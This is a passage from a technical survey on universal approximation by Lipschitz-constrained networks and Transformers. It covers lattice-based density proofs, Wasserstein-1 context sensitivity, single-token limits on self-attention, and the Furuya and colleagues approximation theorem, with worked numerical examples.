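Applying the theorem to sorting networks requires showing that they form a lattice. Given two networks that compute f and g, one can run them side by side, sort the two outputs and keep either the larger or the smaller. But the first layers of both networks now read the same input, so their matrices are stacked, and two stacked matrices of spectral norm 1 can have a combined norm of √2. Anil and colleagues avoided this by limiting each row separately, which stacking does not affect, and obtained universality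 by construction for scalar functions. They left the spectral norm case open.

*Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) proves that its constrained networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function if the final output may be multiplied by a factor of up to √2.

### Residual networks with free width

Murari and colleagues applied the lattice theorem to the gradient-step layers x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which are 1-Lipschitz when ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and τ is between 0 and 2. Their network maps d inputs to h coordinates with an affine map Q, applies a stack of layers satisfying these bounds, and takes the inner product with a unit vector v to produce a single number. They put no limit on Q but kept only the networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. Their Theorem 3.1 states that this family is dense in the scalar 1-Lipschitz functions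 on any compact set, provided that width and depth can grow.

The two conditions of the lattice theorem are easy to check. An affine function can take any two permitted values a and b at x and y, since the slope it needs along the line from x to y is at most 1. One can compute the maximum of two networks by running them side by side, adding identity layers to the shorter one, and sorting the two outputs with a final gradient step with τ = 2. After the first map, running layers side by side does not increase the Lipschitz bound, because each layer acts on its own coordinates and the norm of the combined matrix is the larger of the two norms.

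The 1-Lipschitz guarantee comes from selecting only the networks that satisfy it, because Q can have norm greater than 1. For example, to compute |x|, Q maps x to (x, −x), a gradient step sorts the pair, and v picks the larger number. This network is 1-Lipschitz, but Q has norm √2, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives only an upper bound of √2. With 100 affine functions of nearly the same slope instead of two, the bound could be as large as 10. Furuya and colleagues also define the family in their Transformer theorem by selection.

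Murari and colleagues also gave a more constructive proof. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that these networks can represent every scalar 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many affine pieces exactly. Any such function is a maximum of minima,

f(x) = maxᵢ minⱼ (aᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ),

where no vector aᵢⱼ is longer than 1. The map Q computes all the affine functions at once, and the gradient-step layers sort them pair by pair until only f(x) is left. The width therefore equals the total number of affine functions in the formula.

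Density follows if piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions. In one dimension, one can sample the target and connect the points with straight lines. In two dimensions, Neumayer and colleagues point out that linear interpolation between samples can be too steep. Suppose the target is 0 at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 0.1). The third point is slightly more than 1 away from the other two, so a 1-Lipschitz function can take these values, but the plane through them has slope 10. Neumayer and colleagues instead take a 1-Lipschitz affine function through each pair of samples and combine these functions with maxima and minima, much as in the lattice proof. The resulting function passes through every sample and has the smallest Lipschitz constant possible for those samples.

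### A fixed width and a bound in every layer

Theorem 4.1 of Murari and colleagues removes the need for selection by showing that networks of width d + 3, with explicit limits on every layer, are dense in the scalar 1-Lipschitz functions of d variables. The width stays fixed because the networks compute the affine functions one at a time.

The network stores the input x in d of its coordinates and uses the other three as working memory slots. To compute the minimum of several affine functions, it places the first two in slots one and two and sorts them. It keeps the smaller, calculates the next affine function from the stored x, writes it into the free slot and sorts again. The network moves the first completed minimum to slot three. It then computes each later minimum in the same way, compares it with the value in slot three and keeps the larger there. After the last comparison, slot three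 contains f(x).

Some layers in this network are not 1-Lipschitz. For example, writing a·x next to the stored x can increase distances by a factor of √2. The proof therefore treats the vector as four blocks, the three slots and the stored input, and shows that each block remains a 1-Lipschitz function of the original input. This holds if the norms of the matrices that feed into any one block add up to at most 1. Sorting preserves the property because the maximum and minimum of two 1-Lipschitz functions are 1-Lipschitz. The readout is a weighted sum, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1, so the output is also 1-Lipschitz.

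One can check all these limits from the weights, and standard methods can train the network. But keeping the width fixed makes the network deeper, since the construction needs about one layer for each affine function in the formula. Murari and colleagues did not train any of these networks.

Earlier experiments with gradient-step layers limited the norm of Q to 1 and used no affine maps between the layers. Murari and colleagues note that their theory does not show this design to be dense. They recommend leaving Q unconstrained and adding a penalty during training whenever the norm of the gradient at a randomly chosen input exceeds 1. The penalty encourages a Lipschitz constant near 1 but cannot certify it, because training evaluates it at only finitely many points.

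### Several outputs

The lattice theorem applies only to functions with a single output, because vectors have no maximum. One could approximate each coordinate of a vector-valued function with its own 1-Lipschitz network, but the combined map may then have a constant of up to √c for c outputs, or about 32 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The constant stays at 1 if the maximum norm measures the distance between outputs, since that norm depends only on the coordinate that changes most. Anil and colleagues used this to extend their theorem to vector outputs when the maximum norm is used for both inputs and outputs.

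For the Euclidean norm, Murari and colleagues replace the readout vector v with a matrix whose rows have length at most 1. Their Lemma 5.1 proves that some network of this form comes within ε of any given 1-Lipschitz vector-valued function, but the network itself need not be 1-Lipschitz. For example, adding a ripple of height 0.001 barely changes a function's values but can make the function arbitrarily steep.

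If a network stays within ε of a 1-Lipschitz function, two of its outputs can still differ by at most the distance between the inputs plus 2ε. But using this bound as a certificate would require knowing ε for the trained network, which the lemma does not provide.

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues described the case of several outputs as unknown. A month later, Goujon settled it for the Euclidean norm by proving that plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 are dense in the 1-Lipschitz maps from d inputs to m outputs, for every d and m. The constraint on the weights guarantees that the networks are also 1-Lipschitz. Goujon verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

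The proof starts from finitely many sample inputs xᵢ with target outputs yᵢ, and it doesn't need maxima of networks. Since both the network and the target are 1-Lipschitz, a network that is accurate at closely spaced samples is also accurate between them. The network then has to move each point (xᵢ, 0) to (0, yᵢ), and the second part is the output.

Goujon moves the points by implicit gradient steps, which satisfy a stricter condition than being 1-Lipschitz. If Δ is the difference between two points before the step and Δ′ the difference after it, then

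‖Δ′‖² ≤ ⟨Δ′, Δ⟩.

A direct move from (xᵢ, 0) to (0, yᵢ) violates this condition, because it turns every difference through a right angle and the inner product is zero. A turn through a smaller angle θ is possible if the difference also shrinks by a factor of cos θ. The proof therefore divides the right angle into J equal turns, which together shrink the outputs by

cos(π/2J)ᴶ.

This factor is about 0.88 for 10 turns and 0.988 for 100, and it approaches 1 as J grows. A ReLU network therefore loses some slope whenever it bends a function, but splitting the bend into enough small turns makes the total reduction in slope arbitrarily small.

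The remaining step is to build each turn from ReLU layers. Goujon approximates each turn with a long sequence of projections onto half-spaces. Each projection leaves points on one side of a plane where they are and moves the others to their nearest points on the plane. A ReLU network with norms of at most 1 can compute each projection exactly on a bounded set. The construction does not bound the width or depth, or show that training can find such networks.

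The theorem also answers two older questions that Goujon does not discuss. One, which Anil and colleagues left open, is whether sorting networks with bounded spectral norms are universal. They are, because sorting the pair (t, 0) gives ReLU(t) as the larger number, so a sorting network can imitate any ReLU network without increasing its norms.

Gradient-step networks remain dense even when Q has norm at most 1, because on a bounded set gradient steps can reproduce ReLU, reflections and symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. These are enough to build any norm-limited ReLU network. Each weight matrix, padded with zeros to make it square, equals such a symmetric matrix followed by a series of reflections, and pairs of reflections in parallel planes supply the biases. Q then only has to append zeros to the input, so Q has norm 1. The design from earlier experiments is therefore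 universal, even for several outputs, if its width and depth can grow.

The table compares the density theorems for 1-Lipschitz targets.

| Theorem | Outputs | Network | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckstein | one | one hidden layer | by selection |
| Anil and colleagues | one | sorting, with limits on each row | by construction |
| Murari and colleagues, Theorem 3.1 | one | gradient steps, free first map | by selection |
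| Murari and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | one | gradient steps and affine maps, width d + 3 | by construction |
| Murari and colleagues, Lemma 5.1 | several | gradient steps, free first map | closeness only |
| Goujon | several | plain ReLU, spectral norms at most 1 | by construction |

### How large the networks must be

None of the theorems in the table gives a useful size for the network, but the lattice proof allows a rough estimate. It covers the input set with balls of radius ε/2, and for the unit cube in d dimensions a simple grid uses about (√d/ε)ᵈ of them. With d = 10 and an error of ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁵ balls, and the proof may use a separate function for every pair of centres.

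*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) gives what it describes as the first upper bounds on the depth and size of weight-constrained networks that approximate Lipschitz continuous functions. As the approximation error shrinks, the required depth grows at a rate similar to that in an earlier bound for unconstrained ReLU networks. The GroupSort networks are guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, but they are larger than the ReLU networks except for functions of one variable, where they are smaller.

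*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) studies networks of a given width and depth, with a cap on the product of their weight norms. It equates this product with the Lipschitz constant, although the product is only an upper bound. Its results therefore cover only networks whose Lipschitz constant is certified by this product, and leave out other networks with the same constant.

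No architecture can avoid the growth with dimension. Divide the unit cube into small cubes of side 2ε and place a cone of height ε in each, pointing up or down. Every choice of directions gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and any two of these functions differ by 2ε somewhere. No network can be closer than ε to both, so each function needs its own network. With 10 inputs and an error below 0.1, there are 5¹⁰ small cubes, and specifying the right network takes at least 9.8 million bits. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, the number of bits has more than 2,000 digits. A Lipschitz network of practical size can therefore succeed on images only if the target function is far simpler than most 1-Lipschitz functions.

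## Stability with respect to the whole context

For a fixed context, a stack of gradient-step layers never moves two queries farther apart. But the context is also part of the input, and changing it changes how the layers map the query. For example, an attention layer with a = η = 1 and context tokens 1 and −1 leaves a query at 0 unchanged. If the second context token changes from −1 to 1, the layer moves the same query to −1. The 1-Lipschitz bound does not limit this change because it applies only when the context is fixed.

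Furuya and colleagues therefore separately bound sensitivity to the query with the context fixed and sensitivity to the context with the query fixed. The first bound matters for methods that apply the same map repeatedly and need it not to increase distances. The second limits how much an edit elsewhere in the input can change the output.

### Contexts as distributions

Attention takes a weighted average over the context, so changing the order of the tokens or listing every token twice makes no difference. Only the fraction of tokens with each vector value matters. Furuya and colleagues therefore represent a context of n tokens as a probability distribution that puts weight 1/n on each token's vector. The attention formula then uses averages over this distribution, and it is also defined for infinitely many tokens.

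Each layer uses every context token as a query and moves it to a new position without changing its weight. In the example with tokens 1 and −1, the layer moves them to about 0.24 and −0.24, and each keeps weight 1/2. The next layer receives the resulting distribution as its context.

The distance between two contexts is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that weight must travel to turn one context's distribution of tokens into the other's. For example, if one context lists 0, 4 and 10 and another lists 10, 1 and 4, the plan with the least movement leaves 4 and 10 where they are and moves 0 to 1, so the distance is 1/3. Matching the tokens by their place in the list would instead move them by 10, 3 and 6.

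No plan can cost less, because the 1-Lipschitz function min(x, 1) averages 2/3 over the first context and 1 over the second.

This distance is also defined between contexts of different lengths. Turning the context 0, 10 into 0, 4, 10 requires moving a sixth of the total weight from each end to 4, so the distance between them is about 1.67. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) had already used this distance to bound self-attention on bounded tokens.

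The main gain is that one result can cover contexts of every length. In *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024) proved that for each continuous target and each allowed error, a single ordinary Transformer stays within that error on contexts of any length. Its token dimension and number of heads depend only on the input and output dimensions. Earlier constructions needed longer token vectors for longer contexts.

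### Order and causal masking

The distribution does not encode the order or number of the tokens. For instance, the bit strings 1 and 11 give the same distribution, so no function of the distribution can determine whether the number of ones is odd.

Writing each token's position into its vector restores the order, but a Lipschitz bound can still make the order almost irrelevant to the output. Suppose token i carries the extra coordinate i/n. If two neighbouring tokens swap places, each can be matched with itself, so that only its position coordinate changes, by 1/n. Each token has weight 1/n, so the context moves by at most 2/n². With 1,000 tokens and a context constant of 1, the swap changes the output by at most 0.000002, even if it reverses the meaning of a sentence. Position codes that differ more between neighbours weaken this restriction.

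Causal masking also depends on the order of the tokens. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré give each token a time between 0 and 1. A query at time t attends only to the part of the distribution with times up to t, rescaled to a total weight of 1. The layers update the vectors but not the times.

The query bound for gradient-step layers also holds in this setting, because the visible part of a context is a context in the same region. The context bound is harder to extend, because only a few tokens are visible at early positions. At the second position, only two tokens are visible, so the first token has half the weight there, however long the text is.

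The effect appears even in the simplest masked layer, where all scores are equal and the layer computes running averages. In a text of 1,000 tokens, moving the first token by 1 moves the input by 0.001 on average. The output at position i moves by 1/i, which averages about 0.0075 over all positions. The ratio is therefore about 7.5, and it grows like the logarithm of the length. Castin and colleagues also state their length-independent bound for masked attention with this distance, but their formula gives 1 for running averages, so the bound cannot hold here. With root-mean-square distances, the ratio stays below 2 by Hardy's inequality, but it can still exceed their bound.

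The universality theorem of Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré for masked attention also needs extra assumptions. The token vectors must change gradually with time, and at least a fixed share σ of the weight must be at time zero. If a text has one token at each time, all with equal weight, the second condition limits its length to 1/σ tokens. An alternative version fixes the distribution of times in advance, which for such a text also fixes the length. The theorem therefore covers texts up to any chosen length, but does not guarantee a single network that works for all lengths. Furuya and colleagues treat only unmasked attention in their work on Lipschitz Transformers.

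### The target class

The functions that Furuya and colleagues set out to approximate take a context μ and a query x and return one number F(μ, x). They have to satisfy two conditions:

- For every fixed context, F is 1-Lipschitz in the query.
- For every fixed query, F is C-Lipschitz in the context, measured by the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁.

The constant C can be any positive number. One simple function in the class is C times the average of a 1-Lipschitz function over the context. It does not depend on the query.

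To compare two inputs that differ in both parts, one changes the query first and the context second. The two changes add up to

|F(ν, y) − F(μ, x)| ≤ ‖y − x‖ + C·W₁(μ, ν).

Now suppose every token, including the query, moves by at most d. Matching each context token with its moved copy shows that W₁ is at most d. The output therefore changes by at most d + Cd, or (1 + C)d.

Replacing a single context token has a much smaller effect. Let D be the diameter of the token region, the largest distance between any two possible tokens. Replacing one of n tokens moves a weight of 1/n by a distance of at most D, so the output changes by at most CD/n. For n = 1,000, D = 2 and C = 1, this is 0.002. Adding a token changes the output by at most CD/(n + 1).

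This limit is a problem for any task that depends on a single token. For example, one "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract. If the correct outputs with and without it differ by 1, then C has to be at least n/D. With D = 2, that is 500 for 1,000 tokens and 50,000 for 100,000 tokens, so no fixed C is enough for every length. The limit does not apply if the deciding token is the query, because the first condition lets the output change by as much as the query does.

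A larger C also weakens the guarantee against small changes to many tokens. The table gives the largest possible change in the output for n = 1,000 and D = 2.

| Change in the input | C = 1 | C = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The query moves by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every token moves by 0.01, including the query | 0.02 | 5.01 |
| One context token is replaced | 0.002 | 1 |
| 100 context tokens are replaced | 0.2 | 100 |

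With C = 500, the network can respond to one decisive word, but the bound also allows its output to change by 5 when every token shifts slightly.

Part of this conflict comes from the choice of distance. Castin and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which takes the root mean square of the movements instead of their average. Replacing one token in 1,000 can then count as a change of 0.063 instead of 0.002, and C has to grow only like √n. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by the largest movement of any token, and the required constant then does not depend on n. But with this measure, even a tiny share of weight that moves far makes the distance large, so a context can be far from a slightly longer one with nearly the same distribution.

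### Single tokens in ordinary Transformers

A version of the 1/n limit also holds for ordinary Transformers. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that replacing any one input symbol other than the last changes the output at the last position by at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the weights and the number of layers.

The proof bounds how much attention one token can attract. If all scores lie between −s and s, one token's weight is at most

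1/(1 + (n − 1)e⁻²ˢ).

For large n this is about e²ˢ/n. A changed token passes only this share of its change to each other position. Its own position can change much more because the residual connection carries the token forward, but later layers average that position with all the others. With a fixed number of layers, the effect on the last position still shrinks like 1/n.

Hahn concluded that Transformers cannot model certain simple languages well at every length. One is PARITY, in which the answer depends on whether a bit string contains an even number of ones. Flipping any one bit changes the correct answer but barely changes the output. As the strings grow, the Transformer's predictions become no better than chance, as measured by cross-entropy. A similar argument applies to brackets, where one early symbol can decide whether a later closing bracket must be round or square.

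The limit may apply only to very long inputs. For example, if attention scores can range from −5 to 5, one token among 1,001 can still get 96 percent of the attention. Hahn notes that the results are asymptotic and may not restrict models at practical lengths.

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed that a small effect can still give the right answer by building Transformers that decide PARITY and FIRST correctly at every length. In FIRST, the answer is the first bit. The output has the right sign but shrinks as the string grows. For FIRST with 1,000 tokens and a score of 1 for the first bit, the network assigns the correct answer a probability of about 0.5003. The network is accurate but hardly robust, because a tiny disturbance of the output can reverse its answer.

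They also described two ways to keep the output large. The first is layer normalisation, which can stretch a tiny difference to full size only if it has no stabilising ε, but without ε it is not Lipschitz-continuous. The second is to multiply the scores by log n. A score of 1 then becomes log n, whose exponential is n, so the first bit keeps about half the attention at every length. In experiments, this change helped Transformers handle longer strings than those in training and also helped in machine translation. But it makes the layer depend on the number of tokens, which the distribution does not record, and the layer's context constant grows with n.

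In practice, Transformers learn FIRST well and PARITY badly, although the 1/n limit applies to both. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difference by counting how many single-bit changes reverse the answer. For a string of length n, the count is n for PARITY and 1 for FIRST. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a Transformer fits a function whose count grows in proportion to n, small random changes to its weights substantially alter its output on long inputs. Training is therefore unlikely to find such a solution or stay near it.

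The constant C depends only on the largest effect that a single change can have, so it does not reflect this difference. Both tasks need a C that grows in proportion to n, so a large required C does not mean that a task is hard to learn.

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a Transformer cannot learn some very simple sequences if it must prefer the correct next token by a clear margin. The argument does not hold if the model writes out intermediate steps whose number grows with the input, because each written token is a discrete choice, so a tiny difference in scores can become a large difference in the next input.

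### How large the context constant can be

Each gradient-step attention layer has a finite context constant on a bounded region, but the bound that Furuya and colleagues prove is enormous. Let R be the greatest length of any token and let B = ‖A‖R². For a fixed query, the layer subtracts η times the ratio N/Z, where Z is the average of exp(score) over the context and N is the average of exp(score)·Ay. The proof has three steps:

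1. Every score lies between −B and B, so Z lies between e⁻ᴮ and eᴮ.
2. If the context moves by a distance w, then Z changes by at most eᴮ‖A‖R·w and N by at most eᴮ‖A‖(1 + B)·w.
3. Dividing by Z can enlarge the change in N by a factor of eᴮ. The change in 1/Z is at most e²ᴮ times the change in Z, and it multiplies N, which can itself be as large as eᴮ‖A‖R.

Multiplying out the factors gives

context constant ≤ η‖A‖ [(1 + B)e²ᴮ + Be⁴ᴮ].

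For ‖A‖ = 1 and R = 2, B is 4 and e⁴ᴮ is about 8.9 million. If the tokens can lie anywhere in the ball of radius 2, the largest permitted step is η = 1/2, and the bound is about 18 million.

The factor e⁴ᴮ is larger than necessary because the third step bounds N and 1/Z separately. N/Z is an average of vectors of norm at most ‖A‖R, and using this lowers the bound to η‖A‖(1 + 2B)e²ᴮ, or about 13,400 in the example. Castin and colleagues' bound for ordinary attention, which does not depend on sequence length, has the same exponential factor.

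The factor e²ᴮ cannot be dropped. Suppose the tokens are single numbers, a = 1 and η = 1/2, with the query at 2 and all 2,982 context tokens at −2. The layer then moves the query to 3. If one context token is replaced with a token at 2, the new token's score is 4 and the others' are −4, so it gets e⁸, or about 2,981, times as much attention weight as each of them. It therefore gets about half the total weight, and the query stays at 2 instead of moving to 3. The context has moved by only about 0.0013, so the output changed about 745 times as much as the context. As the share of the context placed at 2 shrinks toward zero, the ratio approaches about 1,490.

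The large constant thus allows attention to find one token among thousands. With ‖A‖ = 1, R = 0.5 and η = 1, the improved bound is only about 2.5, but no token can get more than 1.65 times as much attention as another, so the layer computes something close to a plain average.

If token norms are unbounded, a finite Lipschitz constant may not exist. Cole, Nelsen and Furuya (2026), in *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data*, studied ordinary attention on distributions whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. They proved only Hölder continuity, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the input change raised to a power below 1. If ‖A‖ = 1 and the share of tokens with norm above R is at most exp(−R²), their formula gives a power of 1/21, apart from a logarithmic factor, though they did not try to find the best power. With this power,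 halving the bound on the output change requires an input change about two million times smaller. They also found that attention is nearly Lipschitz in the distribution of the queries but rougher in the context, which supports bounding the two separately.

The context bound also grows quickly with depth. In each attention layer, a context token moves both because its own position has changed and because the rest of the context has. If the layer's context constant is c, the distance between two contexts can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + c. The feed-forward layers do not increase it. Adding up the effects on the query gives, for L attention layers,

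total context constant ≤ (1 + c₁)(1 + c₂)…(1 + c_L) − 1.

The region of possible tokens grows as well. In the example with ‖A‖ = 1 and the largest permitted steps, the radius grows from 2 to 3 after one layer, which raises B from 4 to 9. For two layers, the bound of Furuya and colleagues gives a constant of about 10²³, and the improved bound gives about 4 × 10¹². Smaller steps reduce each layer's constant in proportion, but they also reduce how far the layer can move a query.

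These bounds could not certify a network with a prescribed context constant such as C = 1. Furuya and colleagues instead restrict their approximating family to networks whose actual context constant is at most C, regardless of the layer-by-layer bound.

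## The approximation theorem for Lipschitz Transformers

Universality is well established for Transformers with no limit on the Lipschitz constant. Yun and colleagues proved it in 2020 for fixed-length sequences. *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* (Furuya, Nelsen and Cole, 2026) lists a dozen later papers on constrained architectures, prompting and rates of approximation. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues) gives a general condition for universality and identifies its basic requirement, that the network can distinguish different tokens.

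The theorem for Lipschitz Transformers builds most directly on the work of Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, in which one network handles contexts of every length. If tokens have d coordinates and outputs have d′, their network needs at most d + 3d′ coordinates per token and d′ heads per layer, however small the allowed error. For example, with 10 input coordinates and one output coordinate, it needs at most 13 coordinates per token and one head per layer. Their result does not limit the number of layers or the size of the feed-forward layers.

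Their proof shows that sums of products of simple attention networks, each of which outputs one number, can approximate every continuous function. Feed-forward layers compute the products using squares. This method fails under a Lipschitz bound because the product of two 1-Lipschitz functions may not be 1-Lipschitz. For example, multiplying x by itself gives x², whose slope is 2x. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb therefore build their networks from maxima and minima instead.

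Kratsios, Zamanlooy and colleagues had earlier proved universality for randomised Transformers whose outputs all lie in a prescribed set (*Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers*). Unlike a Lipschitz bound, this constraint does not limit how quickly the outputs change with the input.

### What the theorem states

The networks in Theorem 8 of Furuya and colleagues have the form

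F(μ, x) = v · T(Q(μ), Q(x)),

where μ is the context and x is the query. The affine map Q lifts every token to h coordinates, and Q(μ) is the distribution of the lifted context tokens. T is a stack of gradient-step attention and feed-forward layers, which returns the final query vector. The readout v turns this vector into a single number. The width h, the depth, the map Q and the readout v are all free.

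Of these networks, Furuya and colleagues keep only those in the target class, which are 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context. The theorem is as follows.

Let Ω be a compact set of tokens and let C be any positive number. For every target F* in the class and every ε between 0 and 1, there is a network F of this form, also in the class, such that

|F(μ, x) − F*(μ, x)| ≤ ε

for every context μ and every query x in Ω.

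The same network works for contexts of two tokens, a million or infinitely many. If the target has a context constant of 1, so does the network, although the network's layer-by-layer bound may be in the millions.

### One distance for both inputs

The proof adapts the lattice theorem of Anil and colleagues to functions of a context and a query. The adaptation is small, because the two Lipschitz conditions are equivalent to a single one. A function belongs to the target class exactly when it is 1-Lipschitz for the combined distance

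‖x − y‖ + C·W₁(μ, ν).

Adding the two conditions gives this bound, and holding one input fixed recovers the condition on the other. Pairs of contexts and queries therefore form a single compact metric space, to which the original argument applies.

The only real change is to the separation condition, which originally included pairs of values whose difference equals the distance between the inputs. Furuya and colleagues require only strictly smaller differences, because their networks can come arbitrarily close to the full Wasserstein distance but may not reach it. To compensate, they first multiply the target by 1 − ε/(2(1 + M)), where M is the target's largest absolute value. This changes the target by less than ε/2 and makes it slightly less steep than the Lipschitz limit allows.

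What remains is to prove that the family is a lattice and that it satisfies the separation condition.

### Taking the maximum of two networks

As in the proof for networks without attention, two networks run side by side. Here, each network has its own lifted copy of every token, and a feed-forward layer can update both copies at once.

Attention is harder to combine because a single head gives each context token only one score. If the head's matrix handled both copies, this score would be the sum of the two networks' scores. Suppose the first network scores two tokens 1 and 0, and the second scores them 0 and 1. The first network should weight the tokens 0.73 and 0.27, and the second should weight them 0.27 and 0.73. But both sums are 1, so a single head would give the tokens equal weight for both networks.

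Furuya and colleagues solve this with two consecutive attention layers, each updating only one network's copy. Each layer keeps its original step size, because padding its matrix with zeros does not change the greatest length of the vectors Ay. A layer with two heads could do both updates at once, but they define their layers with a single head.

A final gradient step selects the larger output. Let the two outputs be f = v·z and g = v′·z′, where z and z′ are the final query vectors and v is at least as long as v′. Let u = v/‖v‖ and u′ = v′/‖v‖. A feed-forward layer with W = (−u, u′)/√2 and τ = 2 adds u·max(0, g − f)/‖v‖ to z. Reading the new z with v gives

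f + max(0, g − f) = max(f, g).

Reversing the sign of W gives the minimum. The maximum and minimum of two functions in the target class are also in the class, so the combined network still meets the Lipschitz conditions.

### Separating two inputs

If two inputs have the same context but different queries, a linear function of the query can separate them. Projecting each query onto the unit vector pointing from one query to the other gives two values that differ by the distance between the queries.

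The proof separates contexts using Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which guarantees that for any two contexts there is a 1-Lipschitz function whose averages over them differ by exactly their Wasserstein-1 distance. For example, the contexts {0, 0.6} and {0.3, 0.3} both have mean 0.3, so averaging the tokens does not distinguish them. But the function |y − 0.3| averages 0.3 over the first context and 0 over the second. The difference of 0.3 is the distance between the contexts, since each token has to move by 0.3.

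In general, let φ be the function that duality guarantees. The theorem of Murari and colleagues for networks without attention shows that gradient-step feed-forward layers can compute a 1-Lipschitz function φ̂ as close to φ as desired. The network computes φ̂ for every token, and an attention layer then averages the results.

Furuya and colleagues make softmax attention compute a plain average by giving every token an extra coordinate that starts at zero. They choose A so that Ay is φ̂(y) in the extra coordinate and zero elsewhere. The score of y is φ̂(y) times the query's extra coordinate, which is zero, so all scores are zero and all attention weights are equal. The layer writes −η times the average of φ̂ into the extra coordinate, and the readout multiplies this by −C/η to give C times the average.

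Adding the linear function of the query handles inputs that differ in both query and context. For example, let C = 1, and compare the query 0 in the context {0, 0.6} with the query 0.2 in the context {0.3, 0.3}. A network that computes the average of |y − 0.3| minus x gives 0.3 for the first input and −0.2 for the second. These values differ by 0.5, which equals the distance between the queries (0.2) plus the distance between the contexts (0.3). Scaling and shifting this function can therefore give the two inputs any two values less than 0.5 apart.

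Attention only computes plain averages in all the networks that the proof needs. A single attention layer could compute all of these averages, because its scores stay at zero however many extra coordinates it fills. The theorem would therefore still hold if plain averaging replaced softmax attention. It shows that the Lipschitz design can approximate every function in the class, but not that choosing tokens by their content helps.

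### A complete network for one target

The distance between the query and the mean of the context is a simple target that one can compute exactly. Let all tokens be numbers between −1 and 1, and let m be the mean of the context. The target |x − m| belongs to the class with C = 1, because the mean moves no farther than the Wasserstein distance between two contexts. The following network computes it:

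1. Lift the query x to (x, 0) and every context token y to (y, 0).
2. Apply an attention layer with η = 1 and the matrix A that maps (y, 0) to (0, y). The scores are all zero, so the query becomes (x, −m). Since no Ay is longer than 1, any η up to 2 would be allowed.
3. Apply a feed-forward layer with W = (−1, −1)/√2, no bias and τ = 2. It adds max(0, m − x) to both coordinates, which gives (max(x, m), −min(x, m)).
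4. Add the two coordinates. The larger of x and m minus the smaller is |x − m|.

For the context {0, 0.6} and the query −0.2, the mean is 0.3. The query vector starts as (−0.2, 0), becomes (−0.2, −0.3) after the attention layer, and then (0.3, 0.2) after the gradient step. The output is 0.5, as it should be.

### How much of the bound comes from the construction

Each layer in this network is 1-Lipschitz in the query and the readout (1, 1) has norm √2, so multiplying the bounds gives a query constant of about 1.41. The true constant is 1, because the readout is steepest when both coordinates change together, and moving the query changes only one at a time.

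The gap is much larger for the context. The general bound of Furuya and colleagues gives a context constant of about 69 for this attention layer, and the readout raises it to about 98. The true constant is again 1.

Furuya and colleagues call their Transformers "Lipschitz-continuous by construction". This is accurate for the layers between the first map and the readout, but it holds for the whole network only in the weak sense that some finite Lipschitz constant always exists. The construction does not guarantee the specific constants 1 and C, because the first map and the readout can have any norm. Those constants come from selecting only the networks that satisfy them.

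Furuya and colleagues acknowledge restricting the family in this way and point out that the technique is common in theoretical work. That is a fair defence of the mathematics but does not help anyone who needs a certificate for a particular network.

Limiting the readout to norm 1 would let us see the query bound from the weights. In the worked network, however, dividing the readout by √2 to meet this limit changes the output from 0.5 to about 0.35.

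Another network in the family avoids this loss. It keeps each token as a single number and uses an attention layer with a small matrix A = s and a long step η = 1/s. The scores sxy are then close to zero, so the layer computes approximately x − m. A feed-forward layer with W = −1 and τ = 2 then takes the absolute value of the result. The first map and the readout leave their inputs unchanged, so the query bound is exactly 1.

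With s = 0.1, this network outputs 0.498 instead of 0.5 in the example, and its layer-by-layer context bound is about 1.5 instead of 98. As s approaches 0, the error approaches 0 and the bound approaches 1.

Goujon's later theorem on norm-limited ReLU networks makes it possible to guarantee the query bound in this way for every target in the class:

1. The network computes a finite list of averages over the context, enough to distinguish contexts to the required accuracy.
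2. An attention layer with a small A and a long step writes strongly enlarged copies of these averages into extra coordinates of the query.
3. The target changes only slowly with each enlarged average. As a function of the query and these averages together, it is therefore almost exactly 1-Lipschitz.
4. Gradient-step layers whose first map and readout have norm at most 1 can approximate such a function.

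Such a network is 1-Lipschitz in the query and close to the target, but its Lipschitz constant in the context could still exceed C, because the final layers may respond to the enlarged averages more steeply than the target does.

### Outputs, size and training

The theorem covers only networks that output a single number, so it does not apply to a classifier with several scores or to the updated token vector that a Transformer layer passes on. In their conference slides, Furuya and colleagues list vector-valued targets as a planned extension, which will need a method other than the lattice argument.

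Goujon's proof is such a method for networks without a context. The construction with enlarged averages extends it to Transformers with several outputs, but again without controlling the context constant.

Theorem 8 also gives no bound on the width or depth of the network. Furuya and colleagues describe the proof as constructive because it builds the network from explicit blocks, but it uses compactness to show that finitely many blocks are enough and does not bound how many.

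The number is likely to be very large, because the target depends on a whole distribution. Suppose that tokens are numbers between 0 and 1, C = 1 and the error must stay below 0.001. The counting argument with small cones shows that specifying the right network takes at least 500 bits for functions of the query alone and more than 10 million bits for functions of the context.

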